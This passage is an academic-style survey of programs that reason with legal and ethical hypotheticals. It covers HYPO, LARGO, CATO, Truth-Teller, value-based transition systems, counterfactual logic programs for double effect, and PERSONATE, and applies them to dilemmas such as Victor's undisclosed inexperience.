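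HYPO then argues the other side by searching for a fact that made Data General's position stronger than Widget-King's. It finds the nondisclosure agreements, so it prompts the user to say whether any of the 110 people were under a similar restriction, and how many. If the user asks why a question matters, HYPO cites a case. It can also pose the question as a hypothetical from the start, such as "What if Widget-King had told 100 people, as Midland-Ross did before it lost?"

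A near miss usually marks a gap in the description of a case. If HYPO fills the gap with a supposed fact, as in H1, it produces one interpretation of the original case, but if it changes a number the user supplied, as H2 can, it produces a different case. HYPO can distinguish the two because it records false facts differently from unknown ones. Truth-Teller, by contrast, treated unknown stakes as average.

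The dimensions also partly solve the problem of having too many gaps to explore. HYPO will never generate a hypothetical about an irrelevant fact such as the colour of Widget-King's office walls, because no dimension includes it. But for the same reason, it cannot generate one about an important fact that nobody built into a dimension. Ashley had identified about thirty dimensions by 1986, and the version of HYPO in his dissertation used thirteen.

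### Testing a rule

HYPO varies a case mainly to see which precedents and arguments come into play. A judge often has another purpose, which is to find out whether a proposed rule is any good. In 2008, Ashley, Lynch and colleagues, in *A Process Model of Legal Argument with Hypotheticals*, described this kind of exchange as a process:

1. The advocate proposes a test, meaning a general rule for deciding the case. It must give the result the advocate wants and fit the relevant principles and past decisions.
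2. The judge poses a hypothetical. It shows that the test is too broad if the test covers it but gives the wrong result. It shows that the test is too narrow if the hypothetical should come out like the real case but the test does not reach it.
3. The advocate keeps the test, modifies it, or abandons it and proposes another.

If the charge is that a test is too broad, an advocate who wants to keep it has to argue that the hypothetical resembles the real case and deserves the same result. To modify the test, the advocate argues that the two cases differ and adds a condition that excludes the hypothetical. If the charge is that the test is too narrow, the advocate keeps it by pointing to a difference between the cases, or widens it by accepting that they are alike.

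Ashley and colleagues illustrate the process with *California v. Carney* (1985). Drug agents suspected Carney of trading marijuana for sex in a motor home parked in a lot in downtown San Diego. One agent went in without a warrant or consent and saw marijuana. Carney's vehicle was both a home and a car. American police normally need a warrant to search a home, but the courts had made an exception for cars because a car can be driven away with the evidence and people expect less privacy in one.

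California's lawyer proposed a test under which police need no warrant to search a self-propelling vehicle with wheels. A justice asked about a motor home that had spent three months in a mobile home park, connected to water and electricity. The lawyer kept the test, arguing that police cannot know how long a vehicle has been there. After further hypotheticals, he changed the test to require signs of mobility in general instead of wheels.

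Carney's lawyer proposed the opposite test, that police need a warrant to search any place with the signs of a home. When asked about a big Cadillac with curtains and a bed, he narrowed the test to features of a home that an observer could reasonably see. He then added an exception for vehicles about to move when asked about a van driving down the road.

The purpose of a hypothetical is not always obvious. One justice asked California's lawyer about a camper's tent beside the motor home. Ashley and colleagues take this as an attack on the test as too narrow, since a camper can move a tent as quickly as a vehicle. Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Using Argument Schemes for Hypothetical Reasoning in Law*, are less sure, because the justice may have thought that police should *not* search the tent and that the test therefore gave too little weight to privacy. They prefer the example of a houseboat,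 which has no wheels. The lawyer agreed that the same rule covered it, which in effect widened his test from vehicles to vessels.

The Court allowed the search. It held that the exception applies to a vehicle on the highway, and to one that could be used there but is stationary in a place not regularly used for residence. Bench-Capon and Prakken trace the condition about location to questions like the one about the mobile home park. Their account is a plausible reconstruction, but the majority opinion contains no hypotheticals that would confirm it.

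They also express the balance between privacy and law enforcement as a rule with two thresholds. For a case *c*, let *e*(*c*) be the urgency of the search and *p*(*c*) the privacy that people can expect. If the police have good grounds for a search, they need no warrant when

*e*(*c*) ≥ *t*ₑ and *p*(*c*) ≤ *t*ₚ.

This rule works without numerical values for urgency or privacy. If one search needs no warrant, neither does another that is at least as urgent and involves no greater expectation of privacy. Connecting the motor home to water and electricity increases *p*, and the argument is about whether that increase puts *p* past the threshold.

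Bench-Capon and Prakken point out a difficulty in building such variants. Carney's motor home cannot be in a car park and a mobile home park at once, so the hypothetical has to remove a fact as well as add one, and it is often unclear which facts must go. HYPO avoids the simplest form of this problem when it replaces one value with another, such as changing five people to 150. Bench-Capon and Prakken solve the problem by treating the hypothetical as an argument about the test. To show that a test is too broad, one only needs to find a set of facts that meets its conditions but does not support its conclusion, and those facts don't have to be true of Carney.

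### What the LARGO studies measured

Ashley and colleagues built part of their process model into LARGO, a tutoring program for law students. Students read transcripts of Supreme Court arguments and diagram the tests, hypotheticals and replies, and LARGO suggests improvements where a diagram departs from the model. LARGO does not pose or answer hypotheticals itself.

In a 2006 study, 28 paid volunteers in their first year of law school used either LARGO or an ordinary text editor with highlighting. Among those with lower law school admission test scores, the LARGO users learned more about reasoning with hypotheticals, as measured by a multiple-choice test. In 2007, the researchers repeated the comparison with 70 first-year students who had to take part for a course, and the benefit did not reappear. These students also used LARGO's advice much less.

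A third study, in 2008, tested whether the diagrams reflect legal ability. Twenty-five paid third-year volunteers drew an average of 12.3 relations between the parts of an argument, compared with 7.9 for first-year volunteers and 5.2 for first-year students who were required to take part. Legal training may explain some of the difference, but motivation probably matters too, given the gap between the two first-year groups. In the 2007 group, the number of relations also correlated with admission test scores (*r* = 0.32), but this accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Ashley and colleagues conclude that their model captures something real about legal argument. The evidence is modest, and it concerns how well students reconstruct other people's hypotheticals, which is a different skill from inventing them.

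### What carries over to ethics

Much of HYPO's design would work for Victor's dilemma. A dimension for experience could have three prerequisites: a professional, a client who relies on him, and a kind of work he has rarely or never done. Its focal slot would be the number of such jobs he has completed, and a lower number would favour telling the client. If someone changed "never" to thirty, the last prerequisite would fail and this reason for telling the client would no longer apply, without further editing. The client's possible loss would be a near miss, so the program would ask about it.

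The hard parts of a dimension to fill in are its significance and the cases under it. Rissland and Ashley count a fact as relevant to a claim if a court decided a real case of that kind and expressly noted the fact. Ashley found most of his dimensions in the footnotes of legal treatises and law review articles, where experts had grouped cases that shared a feature, including wins for both sides. HYPO can cite a decision if an opponent asks why fewer disclosures help the plaintiff.

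The nearest equivalent is in professional ethics, where someone could sort the engineering opinions that SIROCCO used by, for example, how much danger the public was in. But these opinions have less authority than precedents. A court may have to follow an earlier ruling that it thinks is mistaken, but an engineer has little reason to follow an ethics opinion after finding a mistake in it, so a dimension based on a few mistaken opinions would be wrong.

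When there are no official opinions, paradigm cases could supply the ends of a dimension. Rissland and colleagues mention "line drawing", a technique in ethics that uses prototypical examples in a similar way. For Victor, the first-time surgeon and the accountant with the new tax form could mark the two ends. Few people would dispute either example, so paradigms can often establish a direction. They are less helpful for cases in the middle of the range, such as Victor's.

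Many private dilemmas have no equivalent of the courts, since no board rules on them and no treatise collects the results. Rick, for example, knows about his father's affair. If his mother already half suspects it, that might favour telling her, because uncertainty is painful, or staying silent, because she may have chosen not to ask. The disagreement is about the direction of the dimension, that is, which choice her suspicion favours. A program that fixed one direction in advance would build in one answer before comparing any cases.

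Ashley objects to the idea, which he associates with the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls, that widely accepted principles determine which similarities matter. He argues that in a lawsuit the party who stands to lose by a principle will not accept it, and the other side will then have to defend it by citing more cases. The same objection applies in ethics, but there may be no decided cases to cite.

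Ashley also suggests how a later program might discover dimensions for itself. If all its best arguments favoured the defendant but the court found for the plaintiff, the mismatch would suggest that a dimension was missing. This would happen with *Data General* if the program lacked the dimension for restricted disclosures. But the court may only have weighed the known facts differently, and Ashley thinks the program would need hypotheticals to tell these explanations apart. Rick's case has no ruling to start this process.

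HYPO's heuristics have a further limit when the question is what someone should do, because none of them gives a party a new course of action. HYPO could make Victor's client richer or poorer but, like Truth-Teller, could not add to Victor's options. The heuristics can add people to a case, such as five outsiders or a former employee, but only in roles that some dimension already provides for.

The process model depends less on a stock of decided cases. Suppose someone proposes a test that professionals must always disclose that they have never done a particular job before. This seems too broad in the case of the accountant with the new tax form, so the proposer limits the test to jobs where a mistake could seriously harm the client. A bad portrait by a painter who has only painted landscapes would do the client no serious harm, but the client might still have a right to know about the painter's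 inexperience. If so, the new test is too narrow. Nobody has to cite an authority, but somebody has to judge that the test gives the wrong answer about the accountant or the painter, whereas in LARGO the transcript already contained that judgement.

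## Why do fixed assumptions limit comparison?

After HYPO, most researchers on legal argument lost interest in hypotheticals. Ashley and his doctoral student Vincent Aleven then built CATO to teach law students. It could distinguish cases and cite counterexamples but not pose hypotheticals. LARGO revived the subject for a while, but Bench-Capon (2023), in *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?*, finds little or nothing on it after 2010. He suggests two causes, which also help explain the ethicists' complaint about Truth-Teller.

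### From facts to factors

Bench-Capon divides a legal decision into four steps. A court accepts facts from the evidence, decides which factors those facts establish, uses the factors to resolve issues (such as whether a company kept its information secret), and reaches an outcome from the issues. Hypotheticals mostly challenge the step from facts to factors. If a lawyer asks about a company that told its secret to 150 people instead of five, the dispute is whether that many disclosures count against the company.

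HYPO started from the facts of a case, so its arguments could address where a dimension stops favouring one side. CATO started from factors that a person had already assigned. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* compares CATO's 26 factors with HYPO's dimensions, and the factors leave out a good deal of detail. One factor covers disclosure to any number of outsiders, so CATO treats telling five people the same as telling 150, although it has a separate factor for disclosure in a public forum. CATO also assigns the same factor, "security measures", to a company that only controls access to its premises and one that has nondisclosure agreements with its employees. The person who codes the case decides where a dimension stops favouring one side, so the question never comes up in the argument.

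A lawyer could still pose a hypothetical that adds a whole factor, such as claiming that the company would have won if the competitor had bribed one of the company's employees. But the other side can simply reply that there was no bribe. Bench-Capon does find a use for hypotheticals that add a new factor to the list itself. Suppose one company lost a past case after revealing its secret in negotiations, and a second company did the same but stressed that the information was confidential. The second company's lawyer can ask whether the first would have won if it had given the same warning. If the court says yes, it has recognised a factor that was not on the list.

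Some programs assign the factors themselves. According to *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024), all factor-based systems relied on people to code the cases until Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus proposed SMILE+IBP in 2009, which identified factors from the text. This saves labour, but if a classifier marks a company's security as adequate, that interpretation is still fixed before the argument starts. In *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022), Bench-Capon and Atkinson instead let an opponent question whether a factor is present. They point out that the same security measures can be adequate or inadequate, depending on how strict a standard the court applies.

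Truth-Teller leaves out the same step. It infers high trust from the fact that Victor is the client's attorney, so it gives the same label to a client who met him yesterday and one who has relied on him for years. Nobody can argue within the program that this client trusts him less than usual.

Bench-Capon's other explanation is that the field turned from deliberating about decisions to justifying them. During oral argument, judges are still using hypotheticals to choose a test. By the time they write an opinion, they have chosen the test, so they state it and apply it. Researchers who model opinions will therefore find few hypotheticals in them. Some machine-learning systems go further and predict an outcome directly from the facts. The explanation they give afterwards may be unrelated to how they reached the prediction.

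This history is plausible, though a short paper cannot show how much either cause contributed. There was also a simpler reason to leave hypotheticals out of CATO. It was designed to teach students to distinguish cases, and how the factors were assigned hardly matters for that. For ethics, the point about deliberation matters more. Victor is still deciding whether to tell the client, and even a well-constructed justification for doing so is of limited use to him if it depends on a guess about what the client stands to lose.

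### Switching points

A *switching point* is the place on a dimension where a factor starts or stops applying. The idea comes from Adam Rigoni. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) reports his proposal that precedents identify these points.

Precedents usually leave a gap where the outcome is unsettled. HYPO's dimension for security measures has eight steps, and the lowest five, in ascending order, are minimal measures, controlled access to the premises, restrictions on visitors, restrictions on employees, and marking the product confidential. Suppose the courts have held that controlled access was not adequate security but that marking the product confidential was. The switching point is somewhere between those two steps, so cases about restrictions on visitors or employees are unsettled.

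Bench-Capon shows how a hypothetical can contest such a case. If the company restricted visitors, its opponent can say that even restricting employees would not have been enough. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that restricting visitors, a weaker measure, was not enough. If the company restricted employees, the opponent can say only that restricting visitors would have been inadequate, and ask why employees should be different. This casts doubt on the company's security without forcing a conclusion. The first hypothetical is more forceful but also riskier, because it goes further beyond the precedent and a judge may reject it.

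The same kind of argument works for Victor, who has handled two such transactions. Suppose everyone agrees that he would have to tell the client if he had handled none, but not if he had handled thirty. Someone who thinks he should tell the client can claim that he would have to even after five. If that is right, he certainly has to after two.

Some factors depend on two dimensions at once. In CATO, "competitive advantage" depends on both the time and the money that the competitor saved. Bench-Capon draws the boundary as a straight line, so that the factor applies when

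*ax* + *by* + *c* ≥ 0.

Here *x* is the time saved, *y* is the money saved, and the constants *a*, *b* and *c* have to fit the precedents. Suppose the factor applied in a past case where the competitor saved six months and $60,000, and in the new case the savings are five months and $60,000. An advocate can argue that with $60,000 saved, even three months would have been enough, so five months is enough too.

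Victor's duty probably has a boundary of this sort. Two past transactions may be enough experience if a mistake would waste the client's afternoon, but not if the client would lose a house. The amount of experience Victor needs depends on the stakes, so a program that sets the stakes to "average" also implicitly affects how much experience is enough.

### Three changes to Victor's and Terry's cases

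McLaren and Ashley's published comparison covers only the original descriptions of Victor and Terry. The three variants below, which are not theirs, come from changing the entries by hand and working out what the program's published rules imply.

If the client already knows that Victor has never done this kind of work, the client's right to know about his inexperience gives Victor no reason to speak. But if someone deletes only the entry for that right, the client's right to the information a consumer needs remains, along with the same high trust and duty. The program would presumably still conclude that fairness supports telling the truth more strongly in Victor's case than in Terry's, even though Victor has nothing left to tell.

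A more careful editor would delete the consumer's right as well, at least if Victor's inexperience was the only information at issue. Victor would then have no fairness reason similar to Terry's. Both men would still have a reason for silence, since both are listed as benefiting from it, so the program would move the pair from "comparable dilemmas" to "comparable reasons". But silence no longer protects Victor's fee or his professional standing. If the editor also deletes those two entries, the cases have no similar reasons for the same action, and the program would classify them as incomparable. That seems right, because Victor no longer has a dilemma, but the program reaches this result only if someone works out that one changed fact requires four deletions.

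Another variation returns to Victor's original case but supposes that Sammie is a danger to smaller children. Three months is a small age difference, but a star player may be much bigger than the others and throw hard enough to hurt them. The age rule then protects children from injury as well as from unfair competition, so the criticality of Terry's reason for enforcing it rises from average to high. The other labels stay the same.

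This triggers the contradiction in the program's strength rule. Read literally, the rule now ranks Terry's reason above Victor's on criticality but below it on trust and duty. The overall ranking depends on how the rule is repaired. If criticality takes priority, Terry's reason is stronger and the original ranking is reversed. If criticality has the same status as the other four qualifiers, neither reason is stronger.

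The program might not generate an argument about which reason is stronger, because criticality also affects the comparison context. The stakes for Victor's client and the danger from Sammie are equally uncertain, which gives four possible combinations.

| | A mistake would cost the client little | A mistake would cost the client a house |
|---|---|---|
| Sammie is no danger | Comparable dilemmas, similar reasons | Incomparable dilemmas, different criticality |
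| Sammie is a danger | Incomparable dilemmas, different criticality | Comparable dilemmas, similar criticality |

These results hold only if an injury or the loss of a house is critical enough to change the context, but McLaren and Ashley's example, Josh and the murderer, is a matter of life and death. The bottom right-hand combination also fits "similar reasons", and their definitions don't specify which context takes priority. Still, whether Victor and Terry have comparable dilemmas may depend on two facts that neither story contains.

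In the last variant, Victor has an experienced colleague who is willing to help. Victor could tell the client about his inexperience and suggest involving the colleague in the same conversation, which might let him keep most of the fee. He could also ask the colleague to check the documents without telling the client, though he might need the client's permission to share them.

Victor now has more options than telling the truth or staying silent, and the reasons no longer divide neatly between those two. Avoiding future harm was a reason to tell, but the colleague can now reduce that harm even if Victor stays silent. Victor may also be able to tell the truth and still be paid, so financial gain is no longer clearly a reason for silence. If someone asks whether Victor or Terry has the stronger case for telling the truth, it is now unclear which alternative telling should be compared with.

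### Which conclusions survive

Truth-Teller's claim that fairness counts for more in Victor's case depends on the client's ignorance, and perhaps on Sammie being harmless. But Victor still has a closer duty to his client than Terry has to the players on other teams under all three changes, because that difference follows from their roles, which are part of the descriptions.

Even this conclusion would fail if Terry's daughter played for another team, and nothing in the description rules that out. If every imaginable interpretation counts, hardly any conclusion holds under all of them. A more useful test is whether a conclusion holds under every *admissible* interpretation, meaning every one that fits the description and is not far-fetched. People may disagree about which interpretations are far-fetched, but they can at least say which assumptions they are prepared to consider.

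*Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) makes this idea exact by defining a case as *stable* if its status stays the same however the unknown facts are filled in. That status may be a decision for either side, or "undecided" if the precedents do not decide the case. A national police force uses a simplified version of the paper's system to help analysts identify fraudulent web shops. The system applies *a fortiori* reasoning. If a new shop is at least as suspicious in every respect as one that an analyst judged untrustworthy, it must also be classed as untrustworthy.

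In one example, a shop has no trustmark (a certificate from an outside company) and has received six complaints. The analyst doesn't yet know whether it has a page of terms and conditions, or whether it advertises a safe payment option that doesn't work. Two past shops, both judged untrustworthy, had no trustmark, a fake payment option and fewer complaints. One had a terms page and the other did not. If the new shop's payment option is also fake, the shop is untrustworthy with or without a terms page. If the option isn't fake, the past cases don't settle whether the shop is trustworthy. The analyst should try to make a payment first, because there is no need to look for the terms page if the option is fake.

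An adviser could treat Victor's case in the same way. The adviser would first establish whether the client already knows, because if so, most of the other questions no longer matter. Odekerken and colleagues observe that HYPO's designers had already proposed varying a case to find out what a lawyer should ask, and that later researchers paid this idea less attention than the rest of HYPO.

The past cases can be incomplete too. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) lets an analyst decide that a working safe payment option makes a shop trustworthy whatever its record of complaints, and store this as one case with the complaints left open. Similarly, a paradigm in ethics could leave a surgeon's fee unspecified, because a surgeon who has never performed a risky operation should tell the patient so regardless of the fee. But if the original judgement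 is wrong, a stable conclusion that depends on it may be wrong as well.

Checking every interpretation soon becomes laborious. Four yes-or-no assumptions about Victor's case give 2⁴, or 16, interpretations: whether the client knows, whether a mistake would be costly, whether a colleague can help, and whether the client has another adviser. Four about Terry's case give another 16, for example: whether Sammie is dangerous, whether Sammie's parents lied about his age, whether the league would cancel past wins, and whether Terry can speak to the parents first. Each comparison pairs one interpretation of Victor's case with one of Terry's, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. One more assumption in each case raises this to 1,024. The numbers grow even faster when an unknown has more than two possible values. Odekerken and colleagues calculate that three unknowns with six values each give 216 combinations,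 and six such unknowns give 46,656.

Often only the two extremes need checking. This works when every unknown has one value that is best for a given side and one that is worst. For Victor and Terry, this means comparing the version of Victor's case that most favours telling with the version of Terry's that least favours it, and then doing the reverse. If Victor has the stronger case both times, he has it in all 256 pairs.

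This comparison works only if each assumption always pushes it in the same direction. An expert check by the colleague pushes the comparison both ways, because the check removes some of the harm that telling would prevent but also gives Victor less to lose by telling. Odekerken and colleagues prove that when values have no simple order, deciding whether a case is stable for one side is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every instance.

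### The case for fixing assumptions

Fixed assumptions make comparison much easier. Once two cases are lists of factors, a program can sort the factors into seven groups according to which case contains them and which side they favour. Bench-Capon explains that a student who wants to distinguish a precedent then has to look in only two groups. If the factors were open to dispute, the student would have to settle those disputes before sorting.

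Two people who run Truth-Teller on the same entries also get the same text, and if one disagrees with it, they can look for the entry or rule responsible. A program that made new assumptions on each run might give them different answers because it had, in effect, compared different dilemmas. This consistency is especially important for the police, since similar web shops should get similar decisions.

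Varying a hard dilemma can also be a way to avoid it. Someone who has to say whether Josh may lie to the murderer could suppose that Judy moved away last year, or that a police officer is standing nearby. Either change removes the question about lying, so the person learns nothing about when a lie is permissible. Variation can be self-serving as well. Victor wants the fee, so he may find it easy to suppose that the client has probably guessed. The casuists whom Pascal mocked had a reputation for this kind of self-serving reasoning.

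How much this matters depends on what the comparison is for. A teacher who uses Josh's case to test a principle has good reason to rule out the police officer. But the real Josh should look for one, and the real Victor should find out whether a colleague can help. Neither should treat a convenient assumption as a fact, especially Victor, who can ask the client.

A program can keep most of the advantages of fixed assumptions without making the assumptions permanent. It can hold them constant during each comparison, list them beside the result, and let the user change one and run the comparison again. Each result is then repeatable, and anyone who suspects that an assumption was chosen for convenience can see it and replace it. The user needs to read only the few comparisons in which the answer changes, rather than all 256.

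## Which representations let a program vary reasons, actors and actions?

A user can change an assumption only if the program represents it explicitly, and can trust the result only if the program works out what else has to change. Truth-Teller did neither, so supposing that Victor's client already knew of his inexperience meant deleting four reasons by hand. Other researchers have represented dilemmas as sets of possible states, causal rules, stories, or actions with branching outcomes. Some of these programs derive the reasons from each action's effects, so the reasons change when the facts do.

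### States, joint actions and values

Hal and Carla both have diabetes. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some soon. Carla has insulin in her house, but Hal does not have her permission to enter, and she will need it herself before long. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman argued that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. The law professor George Christie replied that nobody should die because of poverty, so Hal may take it even if he cannot pay. Christie concluded that Hal has no obligation to pay even when he can.

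Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* (2008), turn this case into a transition system, which is a set of possible states plus a table of how actions lead from one to another. Each state records whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. The model excludes states in which a dead person has insulin, which leaves six states per person and 36 for the pair. The table gives the combined result of what Hal and Carla do at the same step. For example, Hal may take the insulin while Carla does nothing, or Carla may buy more while Hal does nothing.

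The model also has two values, life and freedom, and keeps them separate for each person. A death counts against that person's life, and running out of money counts against that person's freedom. From these materials the program builds arguments on a fixed pattern:

In circumstances R, do A, because A leads to circumstances S, which achieve goal G and so promote value V.

A negative version recommends an action because it avoids a state that would damage a value. For example, Hal's main argument is that he should take Carla's insulin because he has none and will otherwise die.

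An opponent can attack an argument with any of 17 critical questions. They fall roughly into four groups.

| What the opponent disputes | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| The circumstances | Are they as described? Are they even possible? |
| The consequences | Would the action lead to them? Would they achieve the goal, and would the goal serve the value? |
| The choice of action | Would another action do as well? Does this one have a side effect that damages a value? |
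| The other person's part | Will the other person do what the argument assumes? |

One objection to Hal's argument is that Carla will die if she has no money to replace the insulin. Hal's defender can answer that she does have money, or that Hal will pay her. To settle such exchanges, the program needs an *audience*, meaning a ranking of the values. An attack fails if the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacking argument's value. Facts outrank every value, so nobody can reject a fact for being inconvenient. The program then looks for a set of arguments that don't defeat one another and can answer every attack from outside, and to which no further argument can be added without breaking those conditions.

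The description does not mention who has money, so there are four starting states, each an interpretation of the dilemma. Suppose the audience values life above freedom and treats Hal and Carla equally.

| Who has money | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither | Taking the insulin is not justified |
| Only Carla | Hal should take it, and Carla can buy more |
| Only Hal | Hal should take it and compensate her |
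| Both | Hal should take it, and may compensate her or not |

The top row is odd because the program decides against Hal, although one person dies whatever he does and equal concern for both lives gives no reason to prefer either outcome. It does so because an attack succeeds when the values tie, and the argument about Carla's death attacks the argument for taking the insulin, while the argument about Hal's death attacks nothing. Yet when Atkinson and Bench-Capon later ask what law would suit the situation, they treat the two deaths as equally bad. There may be a good reason to favour Carla, such as that the insulin is hers, but nobody encoded one.

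Hal also has to act without knowing whether Carla has money. If Hal has money, he can take the insulin and compensate her, which is acceptable whether or not she has any. If he has none, no choice is right in both states. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking the insulin excusable here, because if Hal left it and Carla could have bought more, he would have died needlessly. They consider an action justified only if it is acceptable in every state the person may be in. This resembles Odekerken and colleagues' idea of stability, applied to actions.

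A user can also change the ranking of values without changing the facts. A self-interested Hal puts his own life above Carla's, but her life above his money, so he pays her if she would otherwise die. A selfish Hal puts his money above her life, so he does not pay her.

The starting states can test a proposed law, much as a judge's hypotheticals test a lawyer's rule. A law that forbids Hal to take the insulin unless he pays seems unfair if only Carla has money, because Hal would die although she could easily have replaced the insulin. A law that lets him take it and requires him to compensate her if he can afford to avoids this result. But if both have money, this law favours Carla for no evident reason.

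Adding an actor takes more work. A simulation by Alison Chorley and Bench-Capon added the State as a third agent, which could give insulin to anyone without it and fine anyone who took insulin without paying. Given the right priorities, the State could keep everyone alive. But if Carla expected free insulin, she never bought her own. Her life was then no longer in danger, so Hal stopped compensating her unless he was unusually generous. Truth-Teller could not have produced this result because it had no way to work out how one person's new options change what another does.

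The same approach would help with Victor's case. Telling the client changes one entry, from "client does not know" to "client knows". If the client already knows, telling them changes nothing, so the program generates no argument for telling them and nobody has to delete one by hand.

Someone still has to write the table of transitions, though, and it is easy to leave out things that any reader would take for granted. In the simple model, Hal can buy insulin if he has money. The story rules this out, so the simulation needed a new entry for whether the chemist was open. Carla could also die after Hal compensated her but before she bought more insulin, so her health needed a third value, "critical", between good health and death. The model also has no hospital, where most people in Hal's position would go first. The program can't find this option through the critical questions about other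 actions, because it answers them from the same table.

### Testing whether a harm is a means

A transition system starts before anyone has acted. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, start from a completed action and its results, and test counterfactuals about them. Their program consists of rules, each of which gives a conclusion and the conditions for it. They adapt a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl but drop his probabilities:

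1. Explain the facts by finding assumptions that account for what happened.
2. Intervene by forcing one statement to be true or false, whatever its usual causes, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Predict what follows.

They use this to apply the doctrine of double effect, which can permit a harm as a side effect of doing good but forbids the same harm as a means to that good. The standard examples involve a runaway trolley about to kill five people. Someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will hit one man. In the Loop variation, the side track curves back towards the five, and they survive only because the man's body stops the trolley.

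Pereira and Saptawijaya supply the rules for the Loop case. Changing one of them gives the ordinary case.

| Ordinary side track | Loop |
|---|---|
| The five are saved if the trolley is on the side track | The five are saved if the man is hit |
| The man is hit if he and the trolley are both on the side track | Same |
| The trolley is on the side track if someone diverts it | Same |
| The man is on the side track | Same |

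The program tests the claim that if the man had not been hit, the five would not have been saved. In the Loop case, the man was hit and the five were saved, and the only explanation for these facts is that someone diverted the trolley. The program keeps the diversion but blocks the rule by which the man is hit. Nothing now saves the five, so the claim is true. Hitting the man was therefore a means of saving them, which the doctrine forbids. In the ordinary case, the same intervention leaves the trolley on the side track and the five alive, so the claim is false and the harm to the man is a side effect.

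In one psychology study that Pereira and Saptawijaya cite, 56% of respondents disagreed with the verdict on the Loop case and thought it permissible to divert the trolley. The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect allows the diversion by distinguishing acting *in order to* hit the man from acting *because* he will be hit. The program captures this distinction with another counterfactual, which tests whether the man would have escaped being hit if nobody had pushed him. In the Loop case nobody pushed him, so he would still have been hit, and Kamm's doctrine permits the diversion. In the Loop-Push case the side track is empty until someone pushes him onto it, so he would have escaped, and both doctrines forbid the plan. To turn the Loop case into the Loop-Push case, a person replaces the fact that the man is on the track with a rule that he is there if someone pushes him.

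The result depends on how finely the rules describe the harm. In the Loop case, the rules refer to the man being hit but not to his death. If someone adds that he dies if he is hit, and then asks what would have happened if he had not died, the trolley still hits him and stops, so the five are saved. His death therefore counts as a side effect, although being hit is a means. Someone who wanted to defend the diversion could choose whichever description supported it.

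A similar problem arises with several actors. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe two allied countries that bomb civilians to terrify an enemy into ending a war. In the example, either country's killings are enough to end the war. If the program removes only one country's killings, the war still ends, so those killings look like a side effect. The program gets the expected answer, that the killings are a means, only if it removes both countries' killings together. Pereira and Saptawijaya ensure this by treating the allies as a single agent, which is sensible, but a person has to make that choice.

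The facts may also have more than one explanation. In another example, lightning strikes a dry forest and a fire breaks out. Without the lightning, there would have been no fire if a storm was the only cause, but there would still have been one if there was also a barbecue. The program can test the counterfactual against each explanation, and a cautious user could accept it only if it holds for all of them. Otherwise, someone has to specify which explanations they prefer.

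### Finding the options a character did not take

So far a person has had to list every available action for each case. A program that reads stories needs a more general source of alternatives, because a story mostly describes what people did. *Computing moral hypotheticals* (Holmes, 2021), an MIT doctoral thesis, presents a program that reads short stories and judges them by what else might have happened. It builds on the observation that people forgive a harm that prevents a worse one, and condemn someone who does nothing when a good action is available. The stories' topics include self-defence, escalating revenge and punishments that are too light. The program breaks each outcome into separate harms instead of giving it a numerical score. Holmes argues that many outcomes, in the program as in life, cannot be ranked against each other.

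Most things a character might have done are irrelevant, so such a program needs knowledge to select among them. Holmes and Winston (2017), in *Character-building stories*, used one way to provide it in an earlier program, PERSONATE, which predicts what a character will do next from what the character has and has not done so far.

The main example is about a girl named Amy. At the playground, she asks Jeff for a ball and he gives it to her, but Teresa then steals it. Later, Amy steals food from the cafeteria for her friend Kate, who has none. On the way home, she passes a toy shop with a robot in it. The hypothetical question is what would happen if she wanted the robot.

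PERSONATE answers with the help of means-ends rules, which connect a goal with a way of reaching it.

| Strategy | Goal | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | X has Z | Y has Z | X takes Z from Y |
| Request | X has Z | Y has Z | X asks Y for Z |

The rules pick out the relevant parts of the story. Asking for the ball and stealing the food are both ways of getting something, so they are relevant to the question about the robot, but walking home is not. The rules also supply actions that are not in the story. For example, Jeff had the ball, so Amy could have stolen it from him.

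The program then compares Amy with four stock characters.

| Character | Known strategies | Will not do | Fit with Amy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist | Theft, request | Break the law | Poor: she stole food |
| Thief | Theft | No limits | Poor: she asked Jeff for the ball |
| Opportunist | Theft, request | No limits | Consistent with what she did |
| Robin Hood | Theft, request | Steal for personal gain | Best: she also passed up a theft for herself |

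PERSONATE selects Robin Hood and predicts that Amy would ask for the robot rather than steal it. It chooses between the last two characters based on the fact that Amy didn't steal the robot. This is weak evidence, because asking Jeff was easy and it worked, so an opportunist might well have done the same.

The story is easy to vary because the program reads simplified English. If Amy had eaten the stolen food herself, for example, the program would recognise theft for personal gain and rule out Robin Hood. That would leave the Opportunist, who might steal the robot or ask for it.

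These rules could also supply options in a moral dilemma. Suppose someone wrote a rule that people who want to avoid a mistake should ask an expert to check their work if one is available. In Victor's case, the program could use this rule to suggest consulting an experienced lawyer, even though the description doesn't mention one. The same rule would apply to a surgeon or an engineer. If the program had no information about whether an expert was available, it could ask, much as HYPO asks about a near miss.

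But PERSONATE can suggest only what its rules cover. The robot is in a shop, and Amy could buy it if she had the money. None of the four characters knows how to buy anything, so PERSONATE suggests only theft and begging. It also predicts what Amy will do rather than what she ought to do, the question Holmes takes up in the 2021 thesis.

### Looking back from each outcome

Even with a complete list of actions, a person rarely knows how each will turn out. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a procedure for choosing under this uncertainty, called hypothetical retrospection. The decision maker imagines each important way things could go and looks back at the choice from that future. The aim is to find an action that would still seem reasonable from every such future, given what the decision maker knew when choosing.

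In one of Hansson's examples, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. A person who tosses and loses gets nothing but can still defend the choice, because it was a good chance. A person who takes the apple has passed up an even chance of something far better. The toss is therefore the better choice, even though it may lead to the worst outcome.

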